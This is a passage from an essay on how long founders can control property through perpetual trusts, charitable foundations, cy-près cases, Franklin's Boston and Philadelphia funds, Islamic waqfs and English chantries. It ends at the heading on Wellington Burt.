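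Settlors may also have wanted perpetual trusts but had lawyers who did not know about them, or they may have found a distant trustee too much trouble before cheap telephone calls and email. The paper has a good answer to the second explanation. Delaware was already attracting trusts from other states in the early 1970s, so rich families would use a distant trustee when they saw a reason to. This is weaker evidence against the first explanation, because Delaware's advantages were well known among lawyers and Idaho's were not.

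Joshua Tate, a law professor, argues instead that many settlors want lasting control regardless of tax. He studied how lawyers and trust companies promoted perpetual trusts on their websites. They featured tax savings prominently, but also promised to protect money from heirs' "bad judgment or misfortune" and to encourage descendants to lead productive lives. Tate concluded that some settlors probably have "truly dynastic intentions". Schanzenbach and Sitkoff reply that advertisements are weak evidence of what customers want, and that lawyers may stress these benefits because clients instinctively dislike the idea of a perpetual trust. One South Dakota trust officer said that clients often became much more interested after hearing the non-tax reasons. That remark could support either side, since it describes clients who had not sought perpetual control but liked it once someone offered it.

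Scotland also has no rule against perpetuities. When the English Law Commission consulted Scottish property lawyers, they could think of only a handful of perpetual private trusts. One dated from the eighteenth century and had become impossible to run because nobody could be sure who the beneficiaries were. Few Scottish trusts lasted more than about a hundred years, and clients rarely asked for longer ones. The Commission's survey was small, and it listed taxation as one reason Scottish settlors preferred short trusts. Scotland is therefore a poor guide to what people would do if tax were neutral, but it does show that allowing perpetual trusts does not necessarily lead many people to create them.

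On balance, tax better explains the timing and scale of the American boom. Idaho had allowed perpetual trusts for 29 years before Congress enacted the GST tax, and nothing in the figures for 1969 to 1984 suggests strong demand for them there. But under the old rule, a settlor could already control property for about a century with a well-drafted clause. The lack of interest in Idaho therefore shows that few people would go out of their way to extend that control, not how many valued the control they already had. Large accounts also arrived in Illinois and Delaware after repeal, and much of that money was above the exemption, so it gained no transfer-tax advantage from lasting for ever. Lower fees may explain why it moved, but Schanzenbach and Sitkoff accept that they cannot exclude a wish for perpetual control.

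Mary Louise Fellows, another law professor, suggested a compromise between the two views, in which the exemption triggered a dynastic impulse that people already had. If she is right, ending the tax advantage would not end the demand for perpetual trusts. Standard forms now exist, lawyers know how to use them, and clients have heard of them.

A founder's reason for choosing a perpetual trust affects how freely courts should change it. If the founder wanted to save tax, a judge who updates the terms after fifty years is probably doing what the founder would have wanted, and Dukeminier and Krier favoured more flexible rules for that reason. If the founder wanted the conditions to bind descendants for ever, the judge is defeating that plan, and Tate warned that this would happen in many cases.

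### The fight over reversal

A single state can do little to restore the old limit now that its residents can appoint a trustee elsewhere. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach say this has reduced the rule to "a mere transaction cost", and they find it hard to imagine any interest group lobbying to bring it back.

The American Law Institute tried persuasion at its 2010 meeting, where members voted unanimously to call the movement towards perpetual trusts "ill advised". They also adopted a new limit, which Waggoner had drafted as reporter for the Restatement of property law. In place of Gray's test of vesting and the fixed period of ninety years, it lets a court modify a trust that has not ended by the death of the last beneficiary who is no more than two generations younger than the settlor. For Agnes's trust, that would be the death of the last survivor among her children and grandchildren. Joan's children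 could receive payments while Joan was alive, but the trust could not run on for their descendants.

This follows Hobhouse's distinction between known and unknown people more closely than the old rule did. It also avoids a flaw in that rule, which often split a generation by counting a grandchild alive when the trust began but not a sibling born later. But a Restatement has no force until a court or legislature adopts it, and a court cannot use it to override a statute that allows perpetual trusts. No court or legislature adopted the Institute's previous list of measuring lives, published in 1983.

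Repeal has academic defenders too. Scott Shepard opposed the Institute's plan in *Which the Deader Hand?* (2012), and Bridget Crawford answered Waggoner in *Who Is Afraid of Perpetual Trusts?* the same year. Perhaps the best argument on their side is that the standard forms lawyers use for these trusts often give each generation a power to hand its share to the next, either outright or in a new trust. Where a trust includes that power, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach consider the dead-hand problem solved, because living people decide at every stage whether the trust continues.

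That goes too far. For tax reasons, the holder of such a power cannot use it for their own benefit. Joan could free her children from the trust, though doing so would forfeit its tax exemption, but she could not free herself. Settlors can also leave the power out, and lawyers told the same authors about clients who had done so because they wanted perpetual control. The argument gives good reason to think that many perpetual trusts will be less rigid than their name suggests, but it does little to justify allowing the rigid ones.

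Waggoner thinks the remedy has to come from Congress, since Congress created the incentive and could remove it for every state at once. In 2005 the staff of its Joint Committee on Taxation proposed barring settlors from using the GST exemption for a trust that benefits anyone more remote than their grandchildren. The staff argued that perpetual exemption contradicted the purpose of the tax and was unfair to people in states that had kept the rule against perpetuities. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach agreed with the first reason but rejected the second, because their figures showed how easily those people could place their trusts in other states. They also doubted the staff's forecast that the change would raise $300 million over ten years, because nobody had the data to make such a forecast.

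The Treasury later proposed a weaker version, which would end a trust's exemption ninety years after its creation, but Waggoner wanted a stricter limit. Congress adopted neither plan, although by his count it amended the tax code six times between 2005 and early 2013. When it raised the exemption to $15 million for 2026, it again set no time limit. Waggoner plausibly attributes this inaction to how far off the lost revenue is. A trust created in the 1990s would have been exempt for about a century even under the old rule, so the government will not start losing revenue until late in this century. A legislator who closed the gap now would annoy donors and trust companies to raise money that would arrive long after he or she had left office.

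State constitutions could be a more immediate obstacle. Horowitz and Sitkoff, who regard a perpetual trust as effectively an entail, found constitutional bans on "perpetuities" in nine states. Five had nevertheless passed statutes allowing perpetual or centuries-long trusts. Horowitz and Sitkoff argue that those statutes are invalid, and that courts in all nine states should also refuse to recognise a perpetual trust that a resident has set up elsewhere.

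The opposing view is that a "perpetuity" means property nobody can sell, so a trust whose trustee can sell its investments is not one. The North Carolina Court of Appeals upheld that state's statute for this reason in *Brown Brothers Harriman Trust Co. v. Benson* (2010). The historical definition supports Horowitz and Sitkoff. In 1682 Lord Nottingham defined a perpetuity by whether the present holder could get rid of the future rights, and the beneficiaries of a dynasty trust cannot do that even if the trustee can sell the investments. Legislators have so far taken the opposing view. Nevada's voters refused in 2002 to remove the ban on perpetuities from their constitution, but three years later the legislature allowed trusts of 365 years. The Texas constitution calls perpetuities "contrary to the genius of a free government", but Texas adopted its 300-year limit in 2021.

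## Perpetual foundations and the rewriting of their purposes

An English landowner in 1700 could endow a school forever but could tie up his family's estate for only a generation or two. Judges gave charities this freedom because charities had to serve the public. *Restricted Charitable Gifts* (2010) quotes Rob Atkinson, a law professor, who describes the arrangement as an exchange in which donors get perpetual control and the public gets wealth that might otherwise have gone to private individuals.

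The exemption is incomplete. A gift that depends on an uncertain event must still reach its first charity within the perpetuity period, though it can then stay with charities for ever. Charities also have less freedom than families to save income. The English Act of 2009 generally lets charity trustees do this for only 21 years, compared with 125 for private trusts.

### What counts, and who can complain

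English law lists the purposes that count as charitable, such as relieving poverty and advancing education or religion, and adds any others that the courts had already accepted. The purpose must also meet the "public benefit requirement" in the *Charities Act 2011*. American courts apply similar tests.

A gift to the public is not always legally charitable. In a Texas case reproduced in CALI's *Creation and Modification of Charitable Trusts*, a will set up a fund for Americans in general, under rules that Congress would write, and barred denying anyone a share because of race, religion or wealth. Opponents argued that the gift broke the rule against perpetuities, while the state attorney general defended it as charitable. The appeal court held the gift void because making people richer regardless of their needs was not a charitable purpose.

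Attorneys general enforce charities' terms in England and the United States. England also has a regulator, the Charity Commission, which can investigate charities and approve new purposes for them. Students, neighbours and admirers of a charity usually have no right to sue. When the Friends of the Barnes Foundation tried to stop the foundation from moving its art collection, a Pennsylvania judge called the group's concern "real and commendable" but ruled that it had no legal interest, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Barnes gets go-ahead to move art* (2008).

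### Cy-près, step by step

Suppose Agnes leaves her house and an endowment to provide a home for retired nurses from one hospital. Decades later, the hospital has closed and the last of its nurses has died. The trustees can ask a court to apply cy-près, a doctrine named after the Norman French for "as near as possible". An American judge would traditionally apply a three-part test.

1. Has the purpose failed? It must have become impossible, illegal or impracticable. Agnes's has become impossible, because no nurses are left. The Uniform Trust Code adds a fourth ground, which Montana Code Annotated's *Cy pres* (2023) section words as "wasteful". That might apply if three nurses remained and the endowment could support five hundred.
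2. Did Agnes have a general charitable intent? The judge asks whether she would have preferred to help other people once her original plan failed, or cared only about that hospital's nurses. If the trustees cannot prove a general intent, the property goes back to her estate.
3. Which purpose is closest to hers? Nurses from a neighbouring hospital would be an obvious choice. A new medical school would be harder to justify, even if it did more good.

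The second step causes many of the disputes. *Beyond Donor Intent* notes that trust documents rarely say what the donor would have wanted, and that interested parties can challenge a claim of general intent because a failed trust returns to the estate. The Uniform Trust Code removes most of the incentive to bring such a challenge. Under Montana's version, the property does not go back to the settlor's heirs just because the purpose has failed. Agnes could name a private person to take it instead, but the Code generally honours such a clause only during the trust's first 21 years. Arkansas extended this to 30 years, according to *Cy Pres Doctrine*, a 2005 table of state laws.

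English judges have had wider powers since 1960. They can act even when a purpose is still possible, if it no longer provides "a suitable and effective method" of using the money, given the spirit of the gift and present social and economic conditions. This wording is now in the Charities Act provisions titled *Cy-près powers and assistance and supervision of charities by court and Commission* (2022).

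In 1928 a retired banker named Gaspard Farrer set up a charity called the National Fund. He gave £500,000 to Barings, his old bank, to invest until the fund could pay off Britain's national debt. He hoped that seeing the fund grow would persuade other rich people to contribute. Parliament had to pass a law to let the fund accumulate for so long. By July 2020 the fund held £512 million, but the debt was £2,004 billion, according to the appeal judgment by Lewison (2023) in *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited v H.M. Attorney General*.

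The fund had risen from about 0.007 per cent of the debt to 0.026 per cent. At that pace it would have needed roughly another six hundred years to match the debt. A High Court judge called its chance of succeeding "vanishingly small" and held that cy-près applied. The trustee wanted to turn the fund into a general grant-making charity, partly to honour Farrer's wish to encourage giving. The attorney general wanted to pay the money towards the debt at once. An economist calculated that this would save the government £5.6 million a year in interest, or £1.19 for each primary-school pupil.

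The judge chose the attorney general's plan, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. The plan matched Farrer's purpose more closely because it put his money to the use he had named, and cy-près gives the founder's purpose more weight than the good the money could do. The plan was also the less useful choice, because several hundred million pounds could have changed a great deal at a few hospitals or schools but made almost no difference to the debt.

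### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, the widow of a California investor, died in 1975 and left most of her estate to help the needy of Marin County, north of San Francisco, and to fund other charitable work there. The estate's main asset was 69,156 shares in an oil company, which the tax authorities valued at about $11.7 million. Shell bought the shares in 1979 for $253 million. By early 1987 the trust held about $450 million, and it had to spend the income in Marin, the second-richest county in the United States (Dale 1987, *The Buck Trust*).

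The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, served five counties and wanted to use part of the income from Buck's bequest in the other four. Like most community foundations, which manage gifts from many local donors, it had a "variance power" to change donors' purposes without going to court. The foundation's committee had to vote unanimously to use this power, but in January 1984 it split four to two with one abstention. The foundation then petitioned a court for cy-près.

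Nobody seriously argued that helping Marin was illegal or impossible, so the foundation had to show that it was impracticable. The foundation argued that spending so much in a rich county was inefficient when others had greater needs. Judge Homer Thompson refused to hear evidence about those needs. The foundation could still try to show that its work in Marin was inefficient, so its staff criticised grants they had previously praised, and the charities that had received them turned against it. After nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its petition and resigned. Some of the other parties continued the case, but the judge ruled in August 1986 that cy-près did not apply. The lawyers received more than $12 million from the trust.

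John Simon, a Yale professor who advised the foundation, argued that foundations normally match the breadth of their work to the size of their funds. He said Buck had not known how much money she was leaving and might have wanted to share the unexpected wealth with Marin's neighbours. The judge found, on good evidence, that she wanted the money spent in Marin whatever its value. She had made five wills with the same restriction, and she and her husband had told their lawyer to keep the shares until they were worth much more. She probably did not expect the price to rise more than twentyfold, but that is a weak reason to override the one restriction she repeated in every will. *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy, 2025) uses the case to suggest that a future trustee might put such questions to an AI system trained on the settlor's records.

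The newer "wasteful" test might not have changed the result. A consultant the foundation hired in 1983 concluded that no level of giving was likely to meet all of a community's legitimate needs. If that is right, a trustee can nearly always find something worthwhile to fund in Marin, and the money is wasted only by comparison with what it could do elsewhere, which is a comparison Thompson had refused to make.

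The foundation's opponents accused it of "will busting", and many people feared that a victory would discourage future donors. Dale knew of no data on whether this happens, and suggested checking whether giving had fallen in Britain after Parliament widened cy-près in 1960. American community foundations seem to have taken the fear seriously. Three months after the ruling, they placed an advertisement that did not mention the variance power and promised that a gift would last for ever, "always carrying out the purpose you originally established".

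### Founders who excluded people by race

Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia merchant who died in 1831, left the city a fortune to run a boarding school for poor white orphan boys. The school, Girard College, refused two qualified black applicants in 1954. Three years later the US Supreme Court ruled that the board running the school was a state agency, so the Constitution barred it from excluding them.

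A Pennsylvania court then removed the city's board on its own initiative and appointed private trustees who swore to follow Girard's will as written. The school stayed white for another decade. Martin Luther King joined a protest outside its walls in 1965, according to Jo Mikula's account for the Historical Society of Pennsylvania. A federal appeals court rejected the change of trustees in 1968. *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Brown* (McLaughlin, 1968) held that a court that chose new trustees to maintain the exclusion had involved the state more deeply than before. The school admitted its first black students that year.

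McLaughlin also wrote that Girard would have been "quietly happy" with the change. There is little evidence for that, and the decision did not depend on it, because the court ruled on the basis of the state's part in the exclusion.

In Macon, Georgia, the same principle led to the loss of the charity. *Evans v. Newton* had established that the city's whites-only park could not lawfully exclude black visitors. The trustees of the founder Senator Augustus Bacon's estate then asked for the land back, while black residents and Georgia's attorney general asked the state courts to use cy-près to delete the racial restriction and keep the park open. The courts refused because Bacon had written in his will that the two races "should be forever separate" in their social relations. The judges concluded that he would rather have had no park than an integrated one, and that he therefore lacked a general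 charitable intent. The land went to his heirs.

The US Supreme Court upheld this result in *Evans v. Abney* (1970). Justice Hugo Black wrote that Georgia's courts had applied neutral rules about a dead man's intentions and that both races had lost the park equally. He called such losses "part of the price we pay" for letting the dead control property. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that closing the park did more damage to Bacon's plan than sharing it. The will forbade any other use of the land, and the heirs could not lawfully exclude black customers from a theatre or restaurant there. Justice William Brennan objected that a public park was closing only because the Constitution required it to admit everyone. The city had spent $46,000 to acquire the land early, and federal workers had turned it from a wilderness into a park.

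Brennan seems right that this was more than a private man's decision, because Georgia had passed a law expressly allowing segregated parks in 1905, six years before Bacon used it. The case also shows the weakness of asking what a founder would have preferred, since Bacon's insistence on segregation strengthened his heirs' claim to the park. Under a statute like Montana's, the failure of the racial restriction would not by itself have returned the park to them.

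### Moving the Barnes

Albert Barnes used the money he had made from an antiseptic to collect art. His foundation's gallery in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, held 181 Renoirs and 69 Cézannes among other works, in arrangements he had designed for teaching. Under his terms, his successors could not lend or move the paintings. He died in 1951, and by the early 1990s his $10 million endowment could no longer support the gallery. A court let the foundation send some of the paintings on a world tour, which raised about $16 million, but legal disputes with its neighbours and the local authority helped put it back in financial trouble.

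In 2002 three other foundations offered to help raise $150 million if the Barnes collection moved to central Philadelphia. Judge Stanley Ott considered the request under equitable deviation, which lets a court change how trustees pursue a purpose but not the purpose itself, according to Quimbee's case summary *The Barnes Foundation, a Corporation*. Ott required the move to be the least drastic change that would work, according to *Keeping Matisse in the Hood* in Super Lawyers. Three art students argued that the foundation could sell land and stored paintings instead. Ott found that these sales would not raise enough and approved the move, although he doubted that the new museum would meet its fundraising targets, according to *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2004).

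Nobody tested the foundation's case very hard. The students could take part only as "friends of the court", with no clear right to appeal, and spent about $30,000 against the foundation's $1.5 million or more. The attorney general was supposed to protect Barnes's terms, but Ott complained that the attorney general's office had acted like a second lawyer for the foundation. The state had also set aside money for the plan to change those terms. Two appropriations totalling $107 million for the foundation had passed more than a year before the final hearings, but apparently nobody mentioned them in court, the Los Angeles Times reported in *What the court didn’t know*.

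The new museum, which opened in 2012, is not in the location Barnes chose, but it reproduces the old rooms and has so far largely kept his arrangement of the pictures. In 2023 the court also relaxed the ban on lending, but allowed no more than twenty paintings to be away at once, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023).

Buck's trustees could follow her terms without outside help, whereas Barnes's needed money from living donors, who wanted something in return. Ildiko DeAngelis, who directed a museum studies programme, asked whether the court had simply "disregarded the wishes of one donor" and turned to others with new promises. Financial trouble gives trustees a reason to ask for changes to a founder's terms and judges a reason to agree, but it does not always free a charity from its founder, as Paul Smith's College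 discovered when it tried to change its name.

### For and against perpetual endowments

The French economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later the king's finance minister, attacked perpetual foundations in a 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie*. He argued that founders often misjudged what would help, and that free support for the poor could encourage more people to depend on it. Even a good plan would decay because founders could not pass on their enthusiasm to later administrators, and society's needs would change in any case. He wrote that if everyone who had ever lived had a tombstone, people would have to pull the stones down to find land to farm. He concluded that governments could redirect or abolish old foundations, and he preferred charities that depended on subscriptions from living members.

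John Stuart Mill agreed that the state could change an endowment's purpose, but he argued in essays of 1833 and 1869 that it should respect the founder's wishes for as long as the founder could reasonably have foreseen conditions. He thought endowments let people try ideas that neither the government nor paying customers would support, and that society could learn from these experiments only if they ran long enough.

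Arthur Hobhouse knew the problem from his work as a charity commissioner and as a member of the body that reformed England's old endowed schools. He wanted all property to have a living owner who could adapt its use to present needs, and he thought the public should be able to refuse a gift whose terms it disliked. Bacon's park, Baconsfield, illustrates his point. Macon accepted the land on Bacon's conditions, spent public money on it for decades, and then lost it when the city could no longer meet those conditions.

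Defenders say that perpetual endowments protect causes the majority dislikes and work that takes longer than an election cycle or a donor's attention span. A scholar of an unfashionable subject, for example, may need an income that no committee can withdraw next year. The political theorist Rob Reich makes a version of this argument in *Just Giving* (2018), suggesting that foundations can risk long experiments that companies and elected governments avoid.

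This is a good reason to let endowments last for decades, but a weaker reason to let them last for ever, since people learn little more from an experiment after its first century. Permanent funding protects bad ideas as well as neglected good ones. Segregation was popular among white Georgians when Bacon wrote his will, and the will would have kept Baconsfield segregated after the public had turned against segregation.

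Courts sometimes protect a founder's decision about how long a charity should last. In *In re Trust B of Wells*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to end a perpetual charitable trust on the sole ground that it was burdensome to run. The settlor had chosen a continuing trust over an outright gift, and the law set a high standard for undoing that choice.

### Limits without an end date

In 1969 the Senate Finance Committee tried to limit the life of private foundations by approving a rule that would have ended their tax exemption after forty years, but the full Senate removed it. The law that passed required foundations to pay out a minimum amount each year, and later amendments set the minimum at 5 per cent of their investments. Reasonable administrative costs count towards this minimum. Quimbee's *In re Estate of Buck* puts the Buck Trust's obligation at about $17 million a year when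 its assets were worth $340 million.

A foundation can obey this rule and still last for ever. If its investments earn a real return of *r* each year, and it spends a share *p* of what it had at the start of the year, its real value after *n* years is its original value multiplied by (1 + *r* − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5 per cent payout, the fund keeps its purchasing power indefinitely at a 5 per cent return, loses half of it in about 69 years at 4 per cent, and loses half in about 34 years at 3 per cent.

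The American rule that foundations must spend something every year does not fix obsolete purposes, but it would have prevented the outcome of Farrer's plan. The National Fund gave the public nothing for more than ninety years while its trustees waited for it to grow large enough to pay off the national debt, which was never likely to happen.

### Founders who set a date

Julius Rosenwald, who built up the retailer Sears, Roebuck, chose an end date for his foundation. He distrusted perpetual endowments, which he thought made trustees cautious, and he expected later generations to produce donors for their own needs. In 1928 he told his trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the foundation closed in 1948 after helping to build about 5,000 schools for black children in the American South.

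Other founders have kept control by arranging for their foundations to close early. John M. Olin, a manufacturer who paid for much conservative scholarship, feared that later trustees would support causes he opposed, as he believed had happened at the Ford Foundation. He wanted people he knew to spend the money, and his foundation closed in 2005. A perpetual foundation gives a founder with Olin's worries less control than a short-lived one, because it must eventually pass to trustees the founder never met.

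The Gates Foundation is by far the largest foundation to have set a closing date. Under its first charter, in 2000, it was to close several decades after the deaths of Bill and Melinda Gates, according to Gates's 2025 letter. In 2025 he brought this forward to 31 December 2045. He will donate nearly all his remaining wealth, about $200 billion, by then, according to the foundation's *Our story* page. The foundation spent just over half that amount in its first 25 years. Gates says he chose the earlier date mainly because he thinks the money can achieve more if the foundation spends it sooner. He would be 90 at the closing date, so he may well outlive the foundation, in which case he would exercise no dead-hand control through it.

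The philanthropy writer Rhodri Davies told PBS in *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* that norms "might be shifting" away from perpetuity. But perpetuity was the most common plan when the Foundation Center, an American research group, surveyed more than a thousand family foundations for a 2009 report. Of these, 63 per cent expected to exist for ever, 12 per cent planned to close and the other quarter had not decided. Such surveys miss foundations that have already spent their money and shut, so they understate how many founders chose an end date. They also record the plans of the people now in charge, which may differ from the founder's wishes.

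## How long founders' wishes have lasted

Anyone who judges by the institutions still standing will overrate founders' chances of directing property for centuries. Merton College, Oxford, dates from 1264 and still draws income from its founder's endowment, but the Crown closed more than two thousand English endowments in the late 1540s, and most of those have left little for a visitor to see. An institution can also survive without following all of its founder's wishes. Merton has admitted women since 1980, which its founder did not plan.

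### Franklin's two funds

Benjamin Franklin set a closing date for his bequests to Boston and Philadelphia, so historians can compare his plan with the funds' full history. The idea for the bequests came from a 1785 parody of Franklin by the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour, in which "Fortunate Richard" leaves a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. Franklin, then 79, thanked him for the idea, according to DeLeon's *Divvying Up Ben* (1993).

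In June 1789, ten months before he died, Franklin added a codicil to his will that left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Philadelphia Reflections' *Franklin Teaches Investing to Boston and Philadelphia* reprints the codicil. The managers were to lend the money at 5 per cent interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship in the city. Each could borrow between £15 and £60, with at least two respectable citizens as guarantors, and had to repay a tenth of the loan every year. Two friends had lent Franklin the money to set up as a printer, and he wanted to do the same for others. He expected public-spirited citizens to run the scheme without pay.

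At 5 per cent compound interest, £1,000 grows to about £131,500 in a century. Franklin put it at £131,000. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works such as bridges and baths, and lend out the other £31,000 for a second century. He multiplied the £31,000 by the same factor of 131 to get £4,061,000, of which the city would get £1,061,000 and the state £3 million. He left them to decide how to spend it, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

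The table converts his forecast at about $4.44 to the pound, the rate at which his executors paid Boston.

| Date | Forecast for each fund | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | $4,444 | $4,444 | $4,444 |
| 1836–37 | $39,800 | $24,300 | at most $23,600 |
| 1891 | $582,000 | $391,000 | about a third of Boston's |
| Early 1990s | $18 million | $4.6 million | $2.3 million |

Boston's fund grew by about 4.6 per cent a year in the first century and 4 per cent in the second. Falling one point short of 5 per cent makes a large difference over a century, because a dollar grows 131-fold at 5 per cent and only 50-fold at 4 per cent.

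The loans to craftsmen failed much sooner than the fund did. Boston lent out nearly all the money in the first few years, but less than 6 per cent of it was on loan by 1836, and the managers made their last such loan in about 1886, according to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General* (1960). William Minot, the fund's treasurer, explained in 1836 that guarantors had had to repay all or part of at least 50 of the 91 loans made since 1811, so borrowers now struggled to find guarantors. He also thought that loans on Franklin's terms no longer helped young married craftsmen much. Meanwhile, fewer young men were serving apprenticeships.

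The office held by some of Franklin's chosen managers also disappeared. He had put Boston's fund under three ministers and the selectmen, the elected officers of a town. When Boston became a city in 1822, its aldermen replaced the selectmen. The state's highest court ruled in 1903 that the aldermen had no authority over the fund, and it appointed new managers the next year, as Swett records in *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*. By then the city treasurer had been holding the public works money for a decade. That money and a matching gift from Andrew Carnegie eventually paid for a technical school.

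Historians have several explanations for why Boston's fund ended with twice as much as Philadelphia's. Whitfield Bell, quoted in Butterfield's *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (1990), credited Boston's wiser investing. A Boston banker thought the reason was "keeping the politicians out", according to Carosa's *The Tale of Two Trusts* (2017). From 1827 Boston kept most of its fund with an insurance company, which paid about 5⅓ per cent in the 1830s. Philadelphia was still lending to craftsmen, and collected its debts badly. In 1837 a city committee found that 109 of the 112 current borrowers had broken the terms. Nineteen had never paid anything, and 58 of the loan agreements may have been too old to enforce.

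Bruce Yenawine, a historian who studied both funds, told DeLeon that Philadelphia's lending was closer to what Franklin wanted. But in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995) he concluded that the managers in both cities had failed to keep the money on loan as instructed. Lending to individuals doesn't fully explain Philadelphia's poor results. Carosa puts Boston's fund at five times Philadelphia's around 1940, so Philadelphia's fund must have grown faster over the next fifty years, when it lent mainly to home buyers. A mortgage lender can recover the debt by selling the house, so Philadelphia's early losses may have come from weak security and careless collection.

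Franklin's heirs also wanted the money, and they sued for it in both states as the first century ended. Franklin had apologised to them in the codicil, explaining that he had never inherited a shilling and so felt no duty to pass on everything he owned. The Boston suit failed but delayed the division of the fund. In Pennsylvania, the heirs argued that a 200-year accumulation was illegal and that the city therefore held the money for them. Heydrick, in *Franklin's Estate* (1892), rejected the claim because a city had no power to act as trustee for private heirs. He did not decide whether Franklin's plan was legal.

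Boston's technical school tried to get the second century's money early. In 1958 the state and city agreed to give it their shares, arguing that no one was left to lend to, but the court refused to end the trust. It held that Franklin also intended to make large gifts to later generations. The court also blocked a 1977 plan to promise the money to Boston University. After the trust ended, the school tried again, relying on the 1958 law, and lost, as Greaney (1993) explains in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General*. The school then received the money anyway, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans*.

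In Philadelphia, the mayor first suggested spending the money on a party with the singers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. After public criticism, a judge set most of it aside for high-school graduates who wanted to enter trades, crafts and applied sciences. Both cities had followed Benjamin Franklin's instruction to wait 200 years, even though the lending scheme it was meant to support had nearly died out in Boston within fifty years.

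### The waqf

The legal scholar Monica Gaudiosi argues that Merton's statutes would have met the requirements of a waqf, an endowment under Islamic law, if their author had written them in Arabic. Muslims were founding waqfs by the middle of the eighth century. The economist Timur Kuran, in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001), argues that the waqf's rigid rules wasted resources and eventually made waqfs easy for governments to seize.

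The founder of a waqf declared, usually in a written deed, that certain land or buildings would serve a stated purpose forever. The deed named the first manager, who could be the founder, and normally explained how to choose later ones. A local judge supervised the manager. Some waqfs paid for mosques, hospitals or soup kitchens. Family waqfs mainly supported the founder's relatives, and helped founders avoid the Qur'an's inheritance rules, which reserve two-thirds of an estate for relatives in fixed shares. They also gave some protection from rulers, who were reluctant to be seen taking sacred property.

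Waqfs came to hold a great deal of property. Toward the end of the eighteenth century, about 20,000 Ottoman waqfs had a combined income equal to about a third of the state's revenue. Kuran collects estimates that waqfs owned half the farmland in Algeria in the mid-nineteenth century, a third in Tunisia in 1883, and an eighth in Egypt and a seventh in Iran around 1923. His figure for Turkey in 1923 is three-quarters, which looks high given his own inference that waqfs controlled about a third of the Ottoman Empire's productive land. He accepts that such estimates rest on debatable assumptions.

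Ordinarily, not even the founder could change a waqf's purpose. Ottoman deeds often listed changes the manager could make to a waqf's operations, but unless the deed said otherwise, he could make only one set of changes. If the deed required him to grow cabbages on a farm, he could not plant apple trees. If the waqf supported an inn for travellers and the trade route moved, he could not transfer the money to a busier inn. The income of a waqf that could no longer serve its purpose went to the poor, but a half-empty inn still served its purpose and might go on receiving money for years. In 1789 the manager of a large charitable complex in Jerusalem decided against employing a money changer, although some of the staff wanted one, because its founder, 237 years earlier, had not provided for the post.

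Kuran thinks founders had good reason to want strict rules, because the rules made it harder for managers to steal and did little harm while the economy changed slowly. Once it changed faster, the rules kept land and money in poor uses. Some instructions were also followed after the institutions they referred to had gone. Fifty years after Turkey abolished its monarchy, a few congregations in Anatolia still prayed for the health of the reigning sultan, as the deeds of their mosques required.

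Waqf managers and judges often evaded the rules. The law limited leases to one year, or three for land, so managers signed long leases that lapsed for a few days at a time. These leases gave tenants a reason to maintain the property, but the tenants' descendants could end up claiming to own it. Some judges took bribes to let a manager exchange a waqf's good farm for a relative's poor one. Kuran argues that even useful evasions did harm, because they made lawbreaking routine and weakened the respect that had protected waqfs from governments.

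Other historians have found that waqfs were more flexible in practice than their written rules suggest. Miriam Hoexter showed that the managers of an Algerian waqf for Mecca and Medina enlarged its endowment between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries by buying, selling and exchanging property. Ronald Jennings found that judges in sixteenth-century Trabzon, on the Black Sea, let managers make repairs and adjust payments to market conditions. Haim Gerber described a Palestinian jurist who allowed a mosque's endowment to go to another mosque if the first had no congregation and the transfer seemed reasonable.

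Kuran replies that changes were expensive because founders' terms could be altered only by finding a sympathetic judge or an ambiguous clause, and that changes nobody attempted have left no trace in court records. This is a fair warning about the evidence, but it makes his theory hard to test, since he could explain a shortage of recorded failures in the same way. The studies of Algeria and Trabzon show that rigidity was not universal, but Kuran's examples of neglected property and disguised leases are good evidence that the rules caused waste. His larger claim, that the rules helped the Middle East fall behind Europe, is much less certain because so much else differed between the two regions. Hoexter, in *The Idea of Charity*, complained that the dynamism of Islamic law had become as much a cliché as its supposed stagnation.

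Religious protection of waqfs worked for long periods. Six Egyptian rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs in the two and a half centuries before 1517, and judges helped defeat most of the attempts. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took hundreds of waqf villages in the 1470s, but his son gave them back. The protection weakened in the nineteenth century. The new Greek state expropriated waqf land covering about a third of the country, and new city governments elsewhere took over waqf property and many of the services it had paid for. Syria abolished family waqfs in 1949, and Egypt abolished them in 1952.

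Kuran attributes much of this to the waqf's inefficiency. Islamic Law Blog's *Calling All Waqf Haters* (2021) suggests looking instead at the relations to God, family and community that waqfs maintained and that modern states wanted to change. The two explanations are compatible, since a government seeking more power over its subjects could also point to badly run land.

### The end of the chantries

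The government closed the English chantries because it had rejected their religious purpose. A chantry paid a priest to say masses for its founder's soul, often for ever, because Catholics believed this shortened a soul's time in purgatory before it reached heaven. Some chantries had already failed for financial reasons. In 1391 the bishop of London merged many of those in St Paul's Cathedral because they could no longer support a priest each.

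In 1547 Parliament gave the property of the remaining chantries to the young Edward VI, whose government was Protestant. The Act condemned "vain opinions of purgatory", but the Crown also needed money. Henry VIII, who ordered masses for his own soul in his will, had obtained a similar power two years earlier to help pay for his wars.

Parliament considered prayer for the dead worthless in any form, so it did not look for a purpose close to the founder's, as a modern court using cy-près would have. Where a founder had also paid the chantry priest to teach local children, the school could continue, and sometimes did. The Crown sold much of the land, and the buyers kept it when Mary I restored Catholic worship in 1553.

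### Wellington Burt's long wait

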